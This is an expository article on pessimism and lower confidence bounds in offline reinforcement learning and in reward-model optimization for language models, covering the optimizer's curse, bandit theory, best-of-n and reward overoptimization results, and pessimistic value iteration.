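# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and in reward optimization for language models

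## What goes wrong when the highest estimated reward is chosen?

In machine learning, pessimism is a way to choose among options whose values must be estimated from limited data. A pessimistic method ranks options by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty, while an ordinary method ranks them by the estimate alone. Researchers developed pessimism mainly for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results. Developers now also use it when tuning language models to score well on a learned measure of human approval. In both fields, choosing the option with the highest estimate causes problems because that estimate is usually too high.

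### The highest of several estimates

Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and a learner has one independent estimate of each. The estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero over many repetitions, and normally distributed (bell-shaped), with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is equally likely to be above or below 0, but the highest of the ten is below 0 only when all ten are, which happens about once in a thousand tries. The highest estimate averages 1.54. With 100 options, that average rises to 2.51, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. A learner who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects an average reward of 1.54 with ten options or 2.51 with 100, but gets 0 in both cases.

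*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. It can occur even when the true values differ, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The learner chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option. The chosen option's true value is at most the best option's true value. The overestimate of the chosen option is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero. This means the average overestimate is never negative, and it is positive if noise sometimes gives a worse option the highest estimate.

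The size of the overestimate depends on how much the options' true values differ. With three equal options and a standard error of 1, the average overestimate is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart, 0.21 if they are 2 apart, and 0.07 if they are 3 apart. These figures are from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the original article, which gave much smaller ones (0.22 for a gap of 1) because of a simulation error. The overestimate is also smaller when the estimates share errors. If every estimate for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a guess that is too high raises all the estimates together and doesn't make one option look better than the others.

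A learner can overestimate the value of an option and still choose as well as possible. If all the true values are 0, for example, it gets less reward than it expected, but no other option would have been better. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value expected before seeing the data. If all options have the same prior expectation and the same standard error, this corrects the estimates without changing their ranking. The ranking becomes suspect when some estimates are less reliable than others.

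### Unequal amounts of data

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate this with the multi-armed bandit, the simplest problem in reinforcement learning, which has one situation, several possible actions, and a random reward after each action. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions, so with a single situation it amounts to a choice of action. The learner has only offline data, a fixed record it cannot add to, such as a hospital's past treatments or logs of human driving. Coverage describes how well that record represents the actions a given policy would take. It is nearly always uneven, because whoever produced the record had no reason to try every action equally often.

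In Jin and colleagues' example, each recorded reward equals the action's true mean plus random noise with variance 1, and the average of N such records has variance 1/N. The variance of 1 comes from the outcomes themselves, since patients respond differently to the same drug, and more records do not reduce it. The variance of 1/N is epistemic uncertainty, which is due to limited data and shrinks as records accumulate. Epistemic uncertainty matters to a learner seeking the best average reward because it makes the observed average differ from the true mean.

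Suppose again that ten actions each have a true mean of 0, but that nine have 100 records each and the tenth has only one. The standard error is 0.1 for each of the nine averages and 1 for the tenth. The tenth action then has the highest average about 44% of the time, though it is no better than the rest. It has the lowest average about as often, but a learner that picks the highest average never chooses it in those cases. The expected value of the highest average is about 0.48, compared with 0.15 if all ten actions had 100 records.

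If the tenth action instead has a true mean of -1, it still has the highest average about 13% of the time, and the learner then loses a full unit of reward. More data on the other nine actions does not help. With unlimited records of them, their averages settle at 0, and the tenth action's single record still beats 0 about 16% of the time. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shows formally that choosing the highest average can leave an error that does not go away even when nearly all the data concern the best action.

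A line of algebra shows where the loss enters. Suboptimality is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy chosen. In the bandit it is at most the sum of two errors:

(overestimate of the chosen action) + (underestimate of the best action)

The estimate for the chosen action is too high on average, because the same random error that raised the estimate also led to the choice. The error for the truly best action averages zero, since which action is best doesn't depend on chance in the data. Jin and colleagues call the dependence between the error and the choice a spurious correlation. A learner that could keep acting would try the chosen action a few more times and its average would fall, but a learner with only offline data can't correct the mistake this way.

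### Rewards learned from human comparisons

The record used to train a language model usually consists of human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers begin with a model that already follows instructions reasonably well, called the reference model. It produces pairs of responses to the same prompt, and annotators mark which response of each pair they prefer. People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on a scale, but a comparison gives no score, so a statistical model has to turn choices into numbers. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

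P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Its score is an estimate of the reward, so it contains some error. The model can score any response, including kinds that no annotator saw.

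The last step trains the policy, which here is the language model itself: it maps a prompt to probabilities over responses. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, training maximizes

average reward-model score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL divergence, or KL distance, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it is measured in nats. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

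This process is still a form of offline learning because the human comparisons are fixed, even though the policy keeps writing new responses. Only the reward model scores these responses. The comparisons cover the kind of responses the reference model wrote, and as training changes the policy, its responses drift toward regions where the reward model had little training data.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method, which optimizes against a reward model without training a policy. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward score. The responses correspond to the options in the earlier ten-option example, and the reward scores correspond to the estimates.

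Its KL distance from the reference model has an exact formula as long as no two responses tie:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. For one random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by that factor. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the responses that best-of-n returns gives the formula. The distance is 1.40 nats for ten samples, 3.62 for a hundred, and only about 10 for sixty thousand, because it grows with the logarithm of n. The computation required grows in proportion to n.

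The expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly like the square root of 2 log n, so when scores are normally distributed, the winning score rises about in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. The square root of the KL distance is therefore a natural scale for plotting the effects of optimization.

### The gold reward model experiment

Practitioners had noticed that training too hard against a reward model eventually made responses worse. In this failure, called overoptimization, further optimization raises the reward model's score while true quality falls. Measuring it properly would take fresh human judgements at every stage of many training runs, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. The gold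 model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels, optimized policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then flattened and fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, these curves fitted the gold score:

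best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient in the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up when they tested it at n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

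Using larger proxy reward models or training them on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. In the runs that varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

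The upward bias of a maximum does not fully explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises by a fixed fraction of every gain in proxy score, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the combined variance of reward and noise. If the two variances are equal, the expected true reward rises half as much as the proxy score. Optimizing such a proxy yields less than the proxy score predicts, but never lowers the expected true reward. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must grow or change in kind on the responses that optimization favors. Gao and colleagues suspected that the proxies failed on responses unlike their training data. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well after it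 stops helping. This explanation resembles the bandit example with one rarely tested action, but it is an interpretation, because the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The design also cannot reveal a gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually want, because it measures only the gap between the proxy and those labels. It is also unclear how well one language model stands in for human judgement when another is trained to imitate it, since their errors may be correlated.

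### What later work found

The same rise and fall in the gold score has appeared beyond the original setting. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with openly available models before testing whether combining several reward models would help. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In a medical test outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

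The pattern is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them perfectly. It cites 2025 theoretical work in which true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to what optimization favours.

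Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The paper's theory, which treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution, implies that the KL distance to which it is worth optimizing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that distance would therefore require roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

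## How does a lower confidence bound choose from fixed data, and when does it beat the highest average?

Most bandit algorithms are designed for learners that see a reward after each choice and can use it in the next one. Many of these algorithms rank actions by an upper confidence bound, which is the estimated reward plus an allowance for uncertainty. Pessimism subtracts the allowance instead, which gives a lower confidence bound. Whether adding or subtracting works better depends largely on whether the learner will have a chance to correct its mistakes.

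### Optimism when the learner can try again

Papers on bandits call each action an arm, after the lever of a slot machine. A learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not playing the best arm every time. Lai and Robbins (1985) proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that any rule that does reasonably well on all problems must have regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. The learner has to keep testing arms that look inferior, because their low rewards so far may be due to chance.

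Their own rule reaches this limit as the number of plays grows. It first finds a leader, the arm with the highest estimated mean among those that have had at least a fixed share of the plays. It then takes the arms in turn and compares each one's upper confidence bound with the leader's estimated mean. If the bound is at least as high, the learner plays that arm next, and otherwise it plays the leader. An arm's upper bound rises while the learner plays other arms, so the learner eventually plays every arm again.

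Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, simplified the idea into a rule called UCB1, which assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. After n plays, of which n_j were of arm j, it plays the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 log n / n_j)

UCB1 plays an arm whose true mean is Δ below the best at most about 8 log n / Δ² times. It plays such an arm only if the best arm's average is far too low, the inferior arm's average is far too high, or the inferior arm's allowance is still above Δ/2. Large errors in the averages are rare, and the allowance shrinks with each play of the arm, reaching Δ/2 after 8 log n / Δ² plays.

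Suppose one arm has averaged 0.5 over 500 plays, and another has returned 1 on its only play. Their upper bounds are 0.66 and 4.53, so UCB1 plays the new arm. If the new arm's true mean is 0.2, UCB1 will play it about 60 times before returning to the old one, losing about 18 units of reward in total. If its true mean is 0.9, each later play of it gains 0.4 on average. With thousands of plays left, the possible gain justifies risking the loss.

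An online learner that always plays the arm with the highest average can get stuck. Further plays correct an average that is too high, but when an arm's average is too low, the learner stops playing it and the average stays too low. Adding an allowance to each average addresses these persistent underestimates. With offline data, no further plays correct the overestimates either, so this reason for adding an allowance disappears.

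### A variance penalty for logged data

Companies that place advertisements or rank search results keep large logs of what they showed and what users clicked. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, used such logs to train a new policy without deploying it first. Each entry contains the user's query, the item shown, the feedback, and the probability that the old policy, called the logging policy, would choose that item. To estimate how a new policy would have done, they weighted each entry by the new policy's probability of choosing the item divided by the old policy's. An entry counts five times if the new policy is five times as likely to show that item.

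This estimate is unbiased, but for some policies it is much noisier than for others. A policy close to the logging policy has weights near 1 and a steady estimate. For a policy that favours items the old one rarely showed, a handful of entries with enormous weights can decide the result. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore capped the weights and added a penalty. They worked with losses, but in terms of rewards their method maximizes

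weighted average reward − λ √(variance of the weighted rewards / number of entries)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also proved a bound on true performance that holds for all the candidate policies at once and contains a variance term of this form. Maximizing the penalized estimate is thus a way of choosing the policy with the best guarantee.

The penalty measures scatter in the logged data, so it can be small even when relevant data is missing. A policy that would never have shown any of the logged items gives every entry a weight of zero, so its estimated reward is zero with no variance. To address this, Swaminathan and Joachims rescaled feedback so that zero is the worst possible reward. Even then, a very large λ can push every other policy's score below zero and make the policy with no data the winner. They also pointed out that if the logging policy never tries some actions,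 there are problems in which learning stays suboptimal however long the log becomes.

The variance term is also difficult to compute. Swaminathan and Joachims approximated it so that they could train on small batches, but a later review in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) still objects that calculating the term takes a pass over the entire dataset, which scales poorly.

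### A penalty based on the number of records

In a bandit with a single situation, the penalty can depend directly on how many records each arm has. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues analyse a rule of this kind in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and picks the arm with the highest value of average reward minus b(a), where

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

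Here A is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of records of arm a, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one bound fails. The LCB rule chooses the arm with the highest lower confidence bound.

The penalty b(a) comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For the average of N independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance of an error of t or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ/A and solving for t gives b(a). The failure chances of the A arms then add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean lies within b(a) of its average.

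Quadrupling the number of records halves the penalty. The number of arms matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Going from 2 arms to 1,000 raises the penalty by about 56% when δ is 0.05.

For the same two arms as before, with δ = 0.05, the arm that averaged 0.5 over 500 records has a penalty of 0.066 and a lower bound of 0.434. The arm that gave a reward of 1 on its only record has a penalty of 1.48 and a lower bound of −0.48. The LCB rule picks the first arm, while a learner that picks the highest average would choose the second because of one lucky result. Rewards cannot be negative, so a lower bound of −0.48 gives no information about the second arm's true mean, but the rule still uses it to rank that arm below the first.

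The rule can also be badly wrong. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.3 over 500 records, which is also its true mean, and another has a true mean of 0.9 and gave a reward of 1 on each of its 3 records. The lower bounds are 0.234 and 0.145, so the rule picks the worse arm and loses an average of 0.6 each time the policy acts. Choosing the highest average would have picked the better arm. The lower bound could not have picked it from any three records, because these three already had the highest possible reward. A fourth record of 1 would have raised its bound to 0.26 and reversed the decision.

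The rule chooses wrongly here partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small samples. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the learner can calculate exact one-sided bounds from the binomial distribution. At the same overall confidence of 95%, these are 0.29 for the arm with 3 records and 0.26 for the arm with 500, so the rule would choose correctly. With a tighter bound, the rule needs fewer good records to choose the better arm, but it can still choose wrongly. If the better arm had two perfect records instead of three, its exact bound would be 0.16 and the rule would again choose the worse arm.

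### Why only the best arm's uncertainty matters

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, give a short argument for pessimism that works for any set of policies and any valid lower bound. They split the suboptimality into three parts:

(true value of the best policy − its lower bound)
\+ (lower bound of the best policy − lower bound of the chosen policy)
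\+ (lower bound of the chosen policy − its true value)

The middle part cannot be positive, because the rule chose the policy with the highest lower bound. The last part cannot be positive either if the bounds hold. The suboptimality is therefore at most the distance between the best policy's true value and its lower bound. In the bandit, this distance is at most 2b(a*), twice the penalty on the best arm, a*.

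The sum no longer includes uncertainty about the other arms, however many there are. For a learner that picks the highest average, it still includes the overestimate of the chosen arm, which can be large when many arms have few records. If the best arm has 500 records, as in the case where the LCB rule chose well, the guarantee limits the loss to 0.13. In the case where the best arm had 3 records, the limit is 1.71, which gives no protection because rewards only range from 0 to 1.

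The lower bound can come from a confidence set, a collection of reward functions consistent with the data, instead of a separate penalty for each arm. Li and colleagues use a policy's worst value over this set as its lower bound. They study contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a situation before acting, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Several shapes of confidence set are valid in this setting. One of them reproduces the LCB rule when each pair of situation and action has its own feature, and has a guarantee at least as good as those of the others they compare, up to logarithmic factors.

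### Single-policy concentrability

Rashidinejad and colleagues use single-policy concentrability to relate the penalty on the best arm to the data as a whole. It is the largest ratio, across actions, of how often one comparison policy takes an action to how often the data contain it. In a bandit, the best policy always plays the best arm, so its ratio, written C*, is 1 divided by that arm's expected share of the records. C* is 2 if the best arm supplies half of the data and 20 if it supplies a twentieth. Much of the earlier theory required the ratio to be small for every possible policy, which means having plenty of data on bad arms too.

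With N records, the best arm has about N/C* of them, and the LCB rule's expected suboptimality is at most on the order of √(C*/N), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For two arms, 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the loss to 0.19 if C* is 2 and to 0.59 if C* is 20, in each case with probability at least 90%. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate than √(C*/N) when C* is 2 or more. The LCB rule achieves this rate without knowing C*, which matters because a learner would have to know which arm was best to know that arm's share of the data.

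In their example, choosing the highest average fails because there are so many arms. Suppose there are 500 records and 500³, or 125 million, arms. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.4 and accounts for about 91% of the records. Every other arm gives 0.42 or 0 with equal probability, for a mean of 0.21. The remaining 45 or so records almost all come from different arms, and about half of them have a reward of 0.42. A learner that picks the highest average almost always chooses an arm with one of those 0.42 records, and so earns 0.19 less on average than the best arm would give.

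With δ = 1/500, the LCB rule gives the best arm a lower bound of about 0.23 and every arm with a single record a bound below −3. The loss from choosing the highest average doesn't shrink as records accumulate, because the number of arms grows with the cube of the number of records. If the set of arms were fixed and each arm kept receiving records, every average would converge to its arm's true mean and the failure would disappear. The example is therefore most relevant when the possible actions far outnumber the records.

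The argument about the best arm applies equally to any other arm: the LCB rule does at worst slightly less well than any arm with many records. This also protects it against doing much worse than past practice. Averaging the guarantee over the arms, weighted by their shares of the data, shows that the chosen arm's true mean falls short of the record's average true reward by at most

2 √( A log(2A/δ) / (2N) )

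With 10 arms, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, that is 0.11, however unevenly the records are divided. In the 125-million-arm example, the average true reward in the record is about 0.38, so picking the highest average does considerably worse than past practice. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, stress that this comparison is useful in practice because the policy that produced the data is often the one currently in use. But it is a modest standard, since the LCB rule that passed over the 0.9 arm did almost exactly as well as past practice, which was to play the 0.3 arm nearly all the time.

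### When copying works better

If C* is below 2, the best arm is expected to make up more than half of the records, so the learner can ignore the rewards and pick the arm that appears most often. This fails only if the best arm makes up half or less of the actual records, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the number of records grows. For C* = 1.5, the best arm's expected share is two thirds, and the chance of failure is at most 0.3% with 100 records. The general error bound for the LCB rule shrinks only with the square root of the number of records.

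Picking the most-played arm is the simplest form of imitation learning, which copies the behaviour in the data. It works here because the policy that produced the data already favoured the best arm. Once C* exceeds 2, another arm may be played most often, and copying can fail completely no matter how much data there is.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the Hoeffding penalty does as well as copying when the data come from an expert and still works when they do not. The penalty is √(L/N(a)), where the learner sets the constant L. At L = 0 the rule picks the highest average, and as L grows without limit it ends up picking the most-played arm. To match the exponential rate at C* = 1.5, L must grow like a power of the number of records N. With L that large, the suboptimality in some problems with C* = 6 is at least of the order of √(L/N), far above the achievable √(C*/N).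 In those problems the best arm supplies a sixth of the data and the other arm is slightly worse. A large penalty lowers the best arm's score more because that arm has fewer records, so the rule picks the other arm at least half the time.

Oddly, the conflict disappears when there are at least two situations. Some situations are then likely to lack any record of their best action, so no method can achieve the exponential rate even with data from an expert. With S situations, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the LCB rule's suboptimality is of the order of

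√( S(C* − 1)/N ) + S/N

up to logarithmic factors, and that this is the best possible for every value of C*. When C* is close to 1, the first term almost vanishes and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as it does for imitation learning. When C* is larger, the square root dominates.

These theorems describe how fast the loss shrinks, and their constants are not meant for practical use. The penalty in the contextual theorem has a factor of 2,000 where the single-situation formula has one half. With two situations, two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty for a situation-action pair stays above 1, the full range of the rewards, until that pair has more than 10,000 records. Until then, the rule would mostly rank actions by how often they appear in the data.

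### The case for treating the signs equally

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They consider rules that rank arms by

average reward + α / √N(a)

A negative α gives the pessimistic rule, zero gives the highest average, and a positive α gives the optimistic rule. If the number of records of each arm is fixed in advance, and a rule is judged by its largest suboptimality over all problems with those counts, then every α within a standard confidence allowance is nearly minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a much smaller worst case. Even an optimistic rule in this range, which favours arms with few records but cannot learn from the result, comes within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable guarantee.

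The arm with the fewest records determines the worst case. If an arm has only 3 records, the data can't show whether it is the best or the worst, so a pessimistic rule may wrongly reject it and an optimistic rule may wrongly choose it. If some arm has only one record, the upper bound on loss that both rules share is larger than the whole range of rewards. In that case, "nearly minimax optimal" means little more than that no method can guarantee a small loss in the worst case.

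Sentenac and colleagues note that the two sets of results are compatible, because Rashidinejad and colleagues hold C* fixed and Xiao and colleagues do not. Fixing C* at 2 limits the comparison to problems in which the best arm is expected to supply at least half of the data. An arm with 3 out of 503 records is then almost certainly not the best, so penalizing it heavily loses nothing. C* would have to be about 168 to include problems in which the 0.9 arm is the best. Xiao and colleagues allow any arm to be the best whatever its count, so in half of their hardest cases pessimism rejects the best arm.

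The argument for pessimism thus depends partly on a belief about how the data arose. If doctors tend to prescribe treatments that work, the best treatment probably has many records, and a low C* is plausible. But if the best treatment is new, it probably has few records. The recorded rewards can't show which case holds, because the treatments whose merits are in doubt have little data.

### Where each rule does well

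Rules with similar worst cases can behave very differently on a particular problem. Xiao and colleagues derive a separate bound for each of the three rules, and the bounds are small under different conditions.

| Rule | Ranks arms by | Data needed for a small loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | average minus allowance | many records of at least one good arm |
| Neutral | average | many records of a good arm and of every arm worse than it |
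| Optimistic | average plus allowance | many records of every arm worse than some good arm |

The pessimistic rule has the least demanding condition. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the other five have one record each. The optimistic rule's bound can match the pessimistic rule's only if the five well-recorded arms are the five worst. That is one of 252 possible choices, so the pessimistic bound is smaller at least 99.6% of the time. With two arms, one of them well recorded, that minimum is only 50%.

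These comparisons are between upper bounds, and a rule with a larger bound might still do better in practice. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran simulations with normally distributed rewards. One set used 100 arms with evenly spaced means. When one arm received 30% of the records and the other 99 shared the rest, the pessimistic rule had the smallest loss, whether that arm was the best or the tenth best. When the best arm, or the ten best, had very few records and the others had plenty, the optimistic rule had the smallest loss.

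With two arms, each of these rules was the best on half of the problems. The researchers then increased the number of arms, choosing at random which half or quarter of them had 100 records each. The share of problems on which the pessimistic rule beat both alternatives quickly approached 100%. This is better evidence for pessimism than the set-ups with one favoured arm, because coverage did not depend on how good an arm was. But the researchers tested only one way of generating problems, and the optimistic rule's successes show that a different way could reverse the result.

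Xiao and colleagues also ask whether some method could match the best reasonable rule on every individual problem. Lai and Robbins showed that online learners can do this in the long run. No method can do it with fixed data, even when there are only two arms. The proof uses a pair of mirror-image problems. A rule tilted toward one arm does extremely well on the problem where that arm is better and worse on the other problem. A rule that favors neither arm does worse on each problem than the rule tilted toward the better arm, and the ratio of its loss to the tilted rule's loss grows without limit as data accumulate.

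The ratio compares very small numbers, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. In the proof's construction, with 100 records of each arm, the even-handed rule picks the wrong arm less than once in a trillion tries. In a strict mathematical sense, the result rules out any rule being best on every problem, but it gives practitioners little reason to worry about which rule they use on easy problems like these.

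### A criterion that favours pessimism

Neither worst-case performance nor performance on each individual problem separates the rules, so Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted criterion. It divides a rule's suboptimality on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when it is known which arm is best. This difficulty is high when the best arm has few records, so a mistake there counts much less than one made when the data contain good information about the best arm.

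By this measure, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal. Its weighted loss is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of records. For both the highest average and the optimistic rule, some sequences of record counts make the weighted loss grow without bound relative to that limit.

The criterion resembles a softer version of a fixed C*. It includes problems whose best arm is poorly covered, but gives mistakes on them little weight. A practitioner who cares about the reward lost has no obvious reason to discount those mistakes. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of when pessimism helps, and say that it doesn't change their finding about individual problems.

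### When the learner can collect some new data

Many real learners fall between the two extremes. A company may train a recommendation system on old logs and then let it learn from new users for a while. Sentenac and colleagues study how the length of that period should affect the choice between upper and lower bounds. If all arms but one have many records and the system will make a single choice, the optimistic rule picks the unknown arm, even when several known arms are good. If the system will make a million choices, the pessimistic rule may never try an arm whose later rewards would have far outweighed any loss from testing it. They propose an algorithm that starts pessimistic and shifts toward optimism as the number of rounds grows, and prove that it does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any point.

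*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the approach to problems where an arm's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so data on one arm also help estimate the rewards of others. The algorithm keeps an exploration budget, measured against a safe baseline, which is the highest lower bound from the old data minus some slack. Before each choice, it considers the arm with the highest upper bound. It adds that arm's lower bound to the lower bounds of all the arms it has played in the new period, then subtracts the baseline for every round. If the total is positive, it plays the arm it is considering. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest lower bound, which adds to the budget.

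The slack controls how much reward the learner may risk relative to the old data. In simulations over a range of problem settings, the algorithm did nearly as well as the better of the purely optimistic and purely pessimistic rules. Only the purely offline learner has no use for this slack, because it gets no new rewards. Its choices can also affect more than one reward.

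## How does the penalty carry over to sequences of decisions?

A doctor treating a chronic illness chooses a treatment at every visit, and each treatment affects the patient's condition at the next visit. The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each of H steps, the learner observes a state, such as the patient's condition, and takes an action. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy now gives an action for every state at every step, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

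A learner could treat each policy as one arm and reweight whole logged sequences, as Swaminathan and Joachims did with single choices. But the weights multiply from step to step. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an example with one state and two actions, where a coin flip chose every logged action. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action over 20 steps, the learner can use only about one sequence in a million, and that sequence gets a weight of about a million. Yet the record contains plenty of data on both actions, which the learner can use with value functions because they treat each step separately.

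### Value functions and the Bellman backup

A policy's value function V_h(s) is the total reward it can expect from step h onward, starting in state s. Its Q-function Q_h(s, a) is the same total if the learner first takes action a and then follows the policy. For the best policy, they satisfy

Q_h(s, a) = expected reward of a in s + expected V_{h+1}(next state)
V_h(s) = highest Q_h(s, a) over all actions a

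The first line is the Bellman backup, which computes the values at one step from the values at the next. Value iteration starts after the last step, where the value is zero because no reward follows, and works backward to the first step. With offline data, the learner must estimate both expectations from records of what followed each action.

Suppose a learner makes two decisions. It first goes left to state L or right to state R. Neither move gives a reward, and the learner knows where each one leads. In L, action a has an average reward of 0.5 over 500 records, and action b has a single record, with a reward of 1. In R, the only action is c, which has an average reward of 0.6 over 500 records. The true mean rewards are 0.5 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.6 for c.

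Ordinary value iteration gives L a value of 1 and R a value of 0.6, so the learner goes left and plays b. It earns 0.2 on average, while the best policy earns 0.6. One lucky record causes both bad choices, including the one at the start, where the learner's estimates of what each action does were exact.

Longer sequences also offer more chances for a lucky estimate. If ten actions at each of two steps all lead to different places, the learner chooses among 100 paths, and the highest of 100 estimates tends to be further above the truth than the highest of ten. Collecting enough data on every path soon becomes impractical. Jiang and Xie note that when paths branch like this, with A actions at each of H steps, some policy must take its path at least A^H times as often as that path appears in the data. For ten actions and five steps, that is a factor of 100,000.

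### Three sources of loss

Jin and colleagues split the loss by following two policies through the problem. They define the learner's error at each state and action as

ι_h(s, a) = (true backup of the learner's own values for step h+1) − (the learner's estimate of Q_h(s, a))

A negative ι means an overestimate. The true backup starts from the learner's own later values, so ι includes only the new error made at step h. The suboptimality of the learned policy is then exactly

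− (expected sum of ι along the learned policy's path)
\+ (expected sum of ι along the best policy's path)
\+ (expected sum, along the best policy's path, of the estimated Q of the best policy's action minus that of the learned policy's action)

Jin and colleagues call these terms spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error. In the example, the learned policy's path has one error, the overestimate of 0.8 for action b, so the first term is 0.8. The estimates on the best path are correct, so the second term is 0. At the start, the learner valued going right at 0.6 and going left at 1, so the third term is −0.4. The three terms add up to 0.4, which is the reward the learner lost.

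As in the bandit, only the spurious correlation comes from using the same data twice, because the data determine both the errors and the path the learned policy takes. The best policy's path doesn't depend on the data. The optimization error can't be positive if the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, adds a penalty Γ_h(s, a) to the usual backward pass. It sets the value after the last step to zero and then does the following for each step, from the last to the first:

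1. Estimate the backup of the next step's values for every state and action, and calculate the penalty Γ_h(s, a).
2. Subtract the penalty from the estimated backup.
3. Raise any negative result to 0, and lower any result above H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can give.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result.
5. Use that action's result as the value of the state, and move to the step before.

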